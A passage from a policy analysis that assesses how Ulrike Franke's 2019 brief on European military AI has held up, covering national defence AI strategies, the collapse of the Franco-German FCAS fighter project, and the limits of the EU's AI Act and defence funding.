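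In 2021 she added a criticism that Franke had not made so directly. She thought Europeans were using AI to fill gaps and improve existing equipment, and were giving less thought to new ways of fighting. SCORPION, a French programme for motorised land forces, and TEN, a German-Dutch communications network, both included AI but were updated versions of projects at least a decade old. On this view, joint projects could go smoothly and still leave European forces operating much as before.

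### Whether there is a race to join

Four months before the brief appeared, Raluca Csernatoni's *Beyond the Hype* (2019) objected to calling the competition in AI an "arms race". Csernatoni did not deny that the United States, China and Russia were competing, but she argued that the term revives Cold War rhetoric, creates insecurity and makes AI-enabled weapons seem normal. In her view, it also treats AI as a weapon, when AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine. She thought the EU could use its market and its power to regulate, as it had with its data protection law, to set standards for responsible AI and perhaps reduce the rivalry. Carnegie Endowment's *Europe and AI* (2020), which Csernatoni co-wrote, repeats the objection and adds that continued use of the race metaphor risks making the competition worse.

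Much of this is compatible with Franke, who also calls AI an enabler and warns of an arms race. Csernatoni, in turn, noticed that Europeans were paying less attention to military applications than the large powers were. The disagreement is about how to judge the countries Franke compares. Franke criticises Germany because it "appears uninterested in the geopolitics of the technology". But anyone who shares Csernatoni's worry might find it useful that a large European state declines to treat AI as a contest between powers.

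Csernatoni had serious doubts about her own alternative. She feared that companies were already turning "ethical AI" into a brand, and she thought the large powers were unlikely to hold back while they believed AI-enabled weapons gave them an advantage. In her view, the EU risked making "empty statements" if it offered guidelines without also leading in funding, research and legislation. This concession brings her rather close to Franke, who wanted the EU to set limits and develop capabilities at the same time.

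### How others used the brief

The brief seems to have attracted citations and summaries but no full review. EU Bulletin printed a condensed version without criticism. It kept much of the introduction and almost all of the conclusion but cut the sections between them, so it placed France and Germany at opposite ends of the spectrum without giving the evidence. A summary from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which had paid for the work, reduces Franke's argument to her request to the Commission and her warning about security cooperation. The FCAS Forum website hosts a copy of the brief.

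Boulanin and colleagues cite the brief twice, once for the statement that member states still see the opportunities and risks of military AI differently, which fairly describes Franke's findings. The other citation is for the claim that the United States or China could "pre-shape" European views, which goes further than her text. She complains that researchers overlook Europe and reports French fears of dependence, but she does not argue that American or Chinese thinking might shape European opinion before Europeans have formed their own. That idea is Boulanin and colleagues' reasonable extension of her argument.

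Soare's EUISS brief says that Europeans, perhaps with the exception of France, see AI chiefly in terms of economic competitiveness, and cites Franke only for the exception. Soare's later chapter in *European Military AI* opens by saying that people often underestimate or neglect Europe's role in the AI race, or cast it as a "third way". It cites "Franke 2019" for this, presumably "Not smart enough", which complains of neglect. These citations draw on Franke's description of the problem, and none concerns her proposal that the Commission should draft a strategy.

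Lingevicius's 2023 article on military AI and the EU does not cite *Not smart enough*, although it cites the five-country paper of 2019, Csernatoni's essay and two of Franke's publications from 2021. His findings also complicate her claim of official silence. In policy documents from across the EU, he found that its institutions discussed military AI actively and that some clearly wanted stronger military capabilities. In his summary of the article, *What does military Artificial Intelligence tell us about the European Union's actorness?*, he calls the EU's position "diluted" because its institutions had different priorities. Several of his sources are later than Franke's brief, so they cannot show that she was wrong about 2019, but they suggest that by the early 2020s disagreement between institutions was a greater obstacle than reluctance to raise the subject.

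One of the two works he cites is Franke's *Artificial Intelligence diplomacy* (2021), a study for the European Parliament's special committee on AI. The Parliament created the committee in June 2020 with a mandate that included military applications. In the study, Franke describes AI as a tool of power politics and says the EU approaches it mainly from an economic, social and regulatory angle. She had said much the same of Germany in 2019. The other work, written with José Ignacio Torreblanca for ECFR, is about how technology shapes European power.

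## How the brief's claims have fared since 2020

Three of Franke's claims can be tested against later events: that European governments avoided military AI, that differing attitudes to it could damage joint weapons projects, and that the Commission was the right body to coordinate. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 complicates the test because it gave every European government a strong reason to think about drones and software. A government that has changed its mind since then may still have been as reluctant in 2019 as she thought.

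### National strategies

The claim that defence ministries were silent would hold up best if most of them had stayed quiet even after the invasion. It would look dated if they had begun to publish, especially if the German ministry had, because Franke doubted that it would.

In 2020 France was still the only EU member state with a published strategy for military AI. NATO adopted an AI strategy in October 2021. The British defence ministry published its own in June 2022, with a separate policy statement on responsible use, and the Spanish, Dutch and Norwegian ministries issued theirs in 2023. In March 2024 the French armed forces minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced a dedicated defence AI agency with about €300 million a year, three times the sum Franke had reported.

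These countries are still a minority in Europe. A ministry can also publish a strategy without changing what its forces do, so the French budget is better evidence than any of the documents. But European governments no longer discuss military AI only when the subject is killer robots.

Germany was slow to settle how its armed forces should use AI. Brink and Stenglin, in *KI im Militär*, reported that the Bundeswehr had decided to buy loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it, while it still had no AI strategy. Industry was pressing ahead, and the defence ministry promised a concept for the autumn. The ministry has since issued one, but only after the EU's AI Act of June 2024, so it came nearly five years after the French strategy at the earliest. In May 2026, Table.Media's *AI guidelines* presented the ministry's rules for human oversight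 of autonomous systems as the result of years of work. This sequence fits Franke's 2019 observation that companies were getting on with military AI while governments avoided the subject.

The ministry also still withholds a good deal of information. In April 2026 the Bundeswehr adopted its first military strategy and classified large sections of it, according to DW's *Germany unveils first-ever military strategy for Bundeswehr* (2026). StratPost's *Germany Unveils New Military Strategy* lists AI, quantum computing and robotics among the technologies that the government wants to develop. Outsiders now know that Germany wants military AI, but they know much less about how it expects to fight with it.

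The clearest sign of convergence came on 2 November 2026, when the British and German defence ministers, Wes Streeting and Boris Pistorius, met in Berlin and announced cooperation on military AI, a missile with a range of over 2,000 kilometres, and a space project (*Germany and UK expand defence cooperation*, 2026). The two governments will extend an existing cybersecurity project, Lighthouse, to joint research, testing and use of AI, according to China Military Online's *Germany, UK accelerate defense cooperation in emerging domains* (2026). They had made a smaller promise in the 2024 *UK-Germany Trinity House Agreement on Defence*, which includes a plan to jointly write doctrine for land warfare with the support of AI.

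So far the new agreement has little content. Euronews' *UK and Germany to jointly develop military AI in 2027* (2026) reports that the governments have named no systems or budgets, and officials and companies will meet in the spring to shape the plan. China Military Online describes the arrangements as a "directional consensus", which seems fair.

A reader of the brief would not have expected Germany to go, in eight years, from giving defence a few sentences in its national AI strategy to planning joint AI development with Britain. Franke allowed that national positions might converge, and this has held up better than her suggestion that some of the differences had deep cultural roots. However, the November announcements don't show whether the two countries agree on how much autonomy weapons should have.

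### The end of the joint fighter

FCAS ran into serious trouble, but that alone does not confirm Franke's warning. She expected the damage to come from France wanting more AI in the system than Germany would accept. A dispute about what the drones could do without an operator, or about which decisions the pilot could leave to software, would support her warning. A dispute over who leads and who builds what is common in joint arms projects and would have happened even without AI.

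Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron gave up the joint fighter in June 2026, after months of deadlock. In a Reuters report, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, Rinke (2026) put the cost of the whole project at €100 billion and described disputes over control and technical specifications. Merz said that Germany, unlike France, did not need a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. Officials in both capitals blamed Airbus and Dassault for failing to agree, according to Space War's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026), an AFP report.

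*The Restructuring of FCAS* (Archambault, 2026), a policy brief from the German Council on Foreign Relations, gives a fuller account based on documents and on interviews with people in government, the armed forces, research and industry. It explains that the partners had agreed to split the work on the fighter into equal thirds, with Airbus holding two because it acted for both Germany and Spain. Dassault wanted a clear lead and reportedly demanded 80 percent of the work in spring 2025, though the company denies this. All the contractors had to agree on decisions, which led to paralysis.

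Archambault nevertheless puts most of the blame on the governments. France wanted a successor to the Rafale, its multirole fighter, and did not necessarily put stealth first. Germany and Spain wanted something stealthier than the Eurofighter and strong in air combat. The governments never reconciled these wishes. In September 2025, eight years after they launched the project, Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, told a parliamentary commission that the partners had not agreed on the size of the aircraft.

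None of these accounts mentions a dispute over AI or autonomy. The work also went better in the parts of FCAS likely to contain most of the AI. The companies responsible for the sensors and for the "combat cloud", the network meant to link aircraft and drones, seem to have cooperated well, and the work on drones recovered from early difficulties. Archambault credits the good results on sensors and the cloud to each main contractor controlling its own package of work. The trouble began with the airframe, but if attitudes to AI had been the obstacle, it should have begun with the drones or the cloud.

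Merz publicly questioned whether a crewed fighter still made sense for the German air force, reversing the roles that Franke had assigned to the two countries. Doubting the need for a pilot is very different from letting software choose targets, but one would not expect it from a country uneasy about military AI.

The case against Franke's mechanism is incomplete because the FCAS partners never built demonstrators. The deadlock over the fighter stopped all the other work from reaching that phase. The partners might have quarrelled later over what a drone may do when it loses contact with its pilot, once engineers had to write the answer into software. Disagreement over AI did not cause FCAS to fail, but the project is poor evidence that such disagreement is harmless.

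Franke's broader worry has held up better than her example of it. She feared that governments would start building a weapon together before finding out that they wanted different things, which is close to what happened. Archambault concludes that ministers must settle requirements early, consulting industry but not letting it lead.

Other Franco-German projects are also struggling, for familiar reasons. Archambault reports that France is reviewing its part in the Eurodrone, a large unmanned aircraft, because of delays and rising costs. The joint project to replace both countries' battle tanks has had internal tensions since the German arms company Rheinmetall joined, according to Gulf Times' *Germany, France close ranks on defence after jet project collapse* (2026). In July the two governments committed only to a research programme for the tank, covering autonomous driving and how crewed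 and uncrewed vehicles can fight together.

At the same meeting, the Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) promised a common European standard that would let fighters and drones of different makes work together. It also agreed to examine a shared data network using AI from both countries. A German official had told AFP that the "nervous system" of FCAS would continue as a European system. Archambault calls talk of continuing parts of the old project "illusory", because contracts have expired or soon will and any new work will need new objectives. Either way, Franke's mechanism could still matter for the common standard, because a drone controlled by another country's aircraft has to follow someone's rules about when it may fire.

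Germany is meanwhile considering other fighters, including the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), the British, Italian and Japanese project that grew out of Tempest. Britain has said it is open to German involvement, and Italy has offered Germany observer status, according to Ziegler's *Italien unterstützt Deutschlands Einstieg in das gemeinsame Kampfjetprojekt mit Japan* (2026). Pistorius expects a decision on an alternative to FCAS by the end of March 2027, according to *Pistorius* (2026), an article on a German aviation news site. Franke listed Tempest among the projects with AI-enabled technologies. These technologies do not seem to have deterred Germany, though it has few other fighters to choose from.

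### What the Commission did instead

The Commission appears never to have written the strategy Franke asked for. That counts only slightly against her as a forecaster, because she recommended the strategy but did not predict it. It matters more whether the Commission brought governments together by other means, and whether its limited powers made her request unrealistic from the start.

Franke had hoped that "ethical AI" could guide military policy too, but the EU's most detailed rules on the subject, in the AI Act, do not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, already left out purely military systems. The legislators reasoned that national security belongs to the member states and that international law is a better place for rules on lethal force. The Act does cover systems that also have civilian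 uses, so a company that sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a police force must meet the Act's requirements for police use.

The EU did set one limit through its budget. Its ban on using the European Defence Fund to develop lethal autonomous weapons, agreed months before the brief appeared, entered the fund's final regulation in April 2021. The ban covers only weapons that allow no meaningful human control over the choice and engagement of targets "when carrying out strikes against humans", and it still allows funding for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. Like the German army's definition, this wording leaves unclear whether autonomous weapons that target crewed tanks count.

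Santopinto's objection that the EU has no formal competence in military AI explains rather well why the AI Act excludes military systems, but it explains the European Defence Fund less well. The EU treaties leave national security to governments and forbid the use of the common budget for military operations, but they also give the EU powers over industry and research. The Commission used those powers to propose the fund, which received almost €8 billion for 2021–2027. Some of the money has gone to work close to Franke's own example of shared training systems, such as STORE, a project to build a common database of images for training recognition software.

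EU spending grew after the American commitment to Europe came into doubt. In March 2025 the Commission published a defence white paper that named AI as a priority, along with quantum technology, cyber and electronic warfare. Two months later the member states approved SAFE, a scheme of up to €150 billion in loans for arms purchases, including AI. To borrow, a government sends the Commission a national investment plan, a procedure quite close to the one Franke proposed. But governments are submitting lists of planned purchases, without having to explain what their armies want AI for or what they would refuse to do with it.

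The competence objection therefore holds for regulation but mostly not for funding. A consultation on military AI would have needed even less legal power than the fund did, so the absence of a consultation probably has more to do with politics. Csernatoni reports in *Europe Needs a Strategy for its Turn to New Defense Tech* (Carnegie Europe, 2026) that several national governments remain wary of defence projects led by the Commission and insist that choices about capabilities belong to member states and NATO. The British-German plan for military AI and the Franco-German plan for a combat standard both began as intergovernmental projects.

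### The complaints of 2026

Analysts still criticise European thinking. The criticism closest to Franke's comes from Gerrit Wissler, a Bundeswehr officer who wrote *The Unfinished Military Revolution* (2026) for CSDS, a research centre in Brussels. Wissler argues that new technology transforms war only when armed forces combine it with new concepts and forms of organisation. In Ukraine, he writes, software now changes within weeks or days. Europeans have responded by rearming with familiar kinds of weapon, and they lack a common framework for autonomous, networked warfare. He thinks they tend to leave the highest level of strategic thinking to the United States.

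Like Franke's title, Wissler's argument is a complaint about poor thinking, but Franke saw governments avoiding the subject, while Wissler sees them spending heavily without having worked out how they will fight. It is also a small change that a German officer put his name to such an argument, since the ministry was reportedly displeased with the army's 2019 paper.

Csernatoni similarly argues that the EU is paying for a turn to defence technology without a clear account of the wars it is preparing for, the effects it wants or the political limits it means to keep. But she calls dependence on foreign technology "the harder issue". By some estimates, the EU imports around 80 percent of its digital infrastructure, and most of the foundation models used there (large general-purpose systems on which others build) come from elsewhere. These figures cover the whole economy, so they only roughly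 indicate how dependent European armed forces are.

A brief by three researchers at ICDS (2026), a think-tank in Tallinn, focuses on Europe's dependence on the United States. European members of NATO have adopted AI unevenly, and the United States leads in both military use and the industry. NATO governments had begun to agree on principles for responsible use, and Europeans assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with them. The second Trump administration has since put speed ahead of many of those concerns. The researchers conclude that Europeans must be able to use AI, including advanced models, in defence without the United States. Soare worried in 2020 that Europeans would fail to keep up with American forces, but on the ICDS account, keeping up by buying American weapons now also carries a risk.

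Common standards could create the same dependence less visibly. Allies need them for their systems to work together, but ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* warns that whoever defines the standards will control how the others operate and upgrade their forces. The GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* gives more weight to the risk of a split, because NATO prioritizes interoperability and the EU prioritizes technological sovereignty. It warns that an "unmanaged decoupling" would leave allies less ready in a crisis.

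The French documents and Franke's June 2019 paper had both raised the subject of dependence before 2026. The technology has since changed. An army can train a narrow system on its own drone footage, but the most capable general-purpose models now come from a few companies, mostly American. A European defence ministry could know exactly what it wanted from AI and still lack a supplier it trusted. More thinking of the kind Franke asked for would help the ministry choose which dependencies to accept, but would not supply the models.

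Csernatoni also reports that some Europeans ask whether the EU needs another strategy or should simply carry out those it has, a question that would have made little sense for military AI in 2019.
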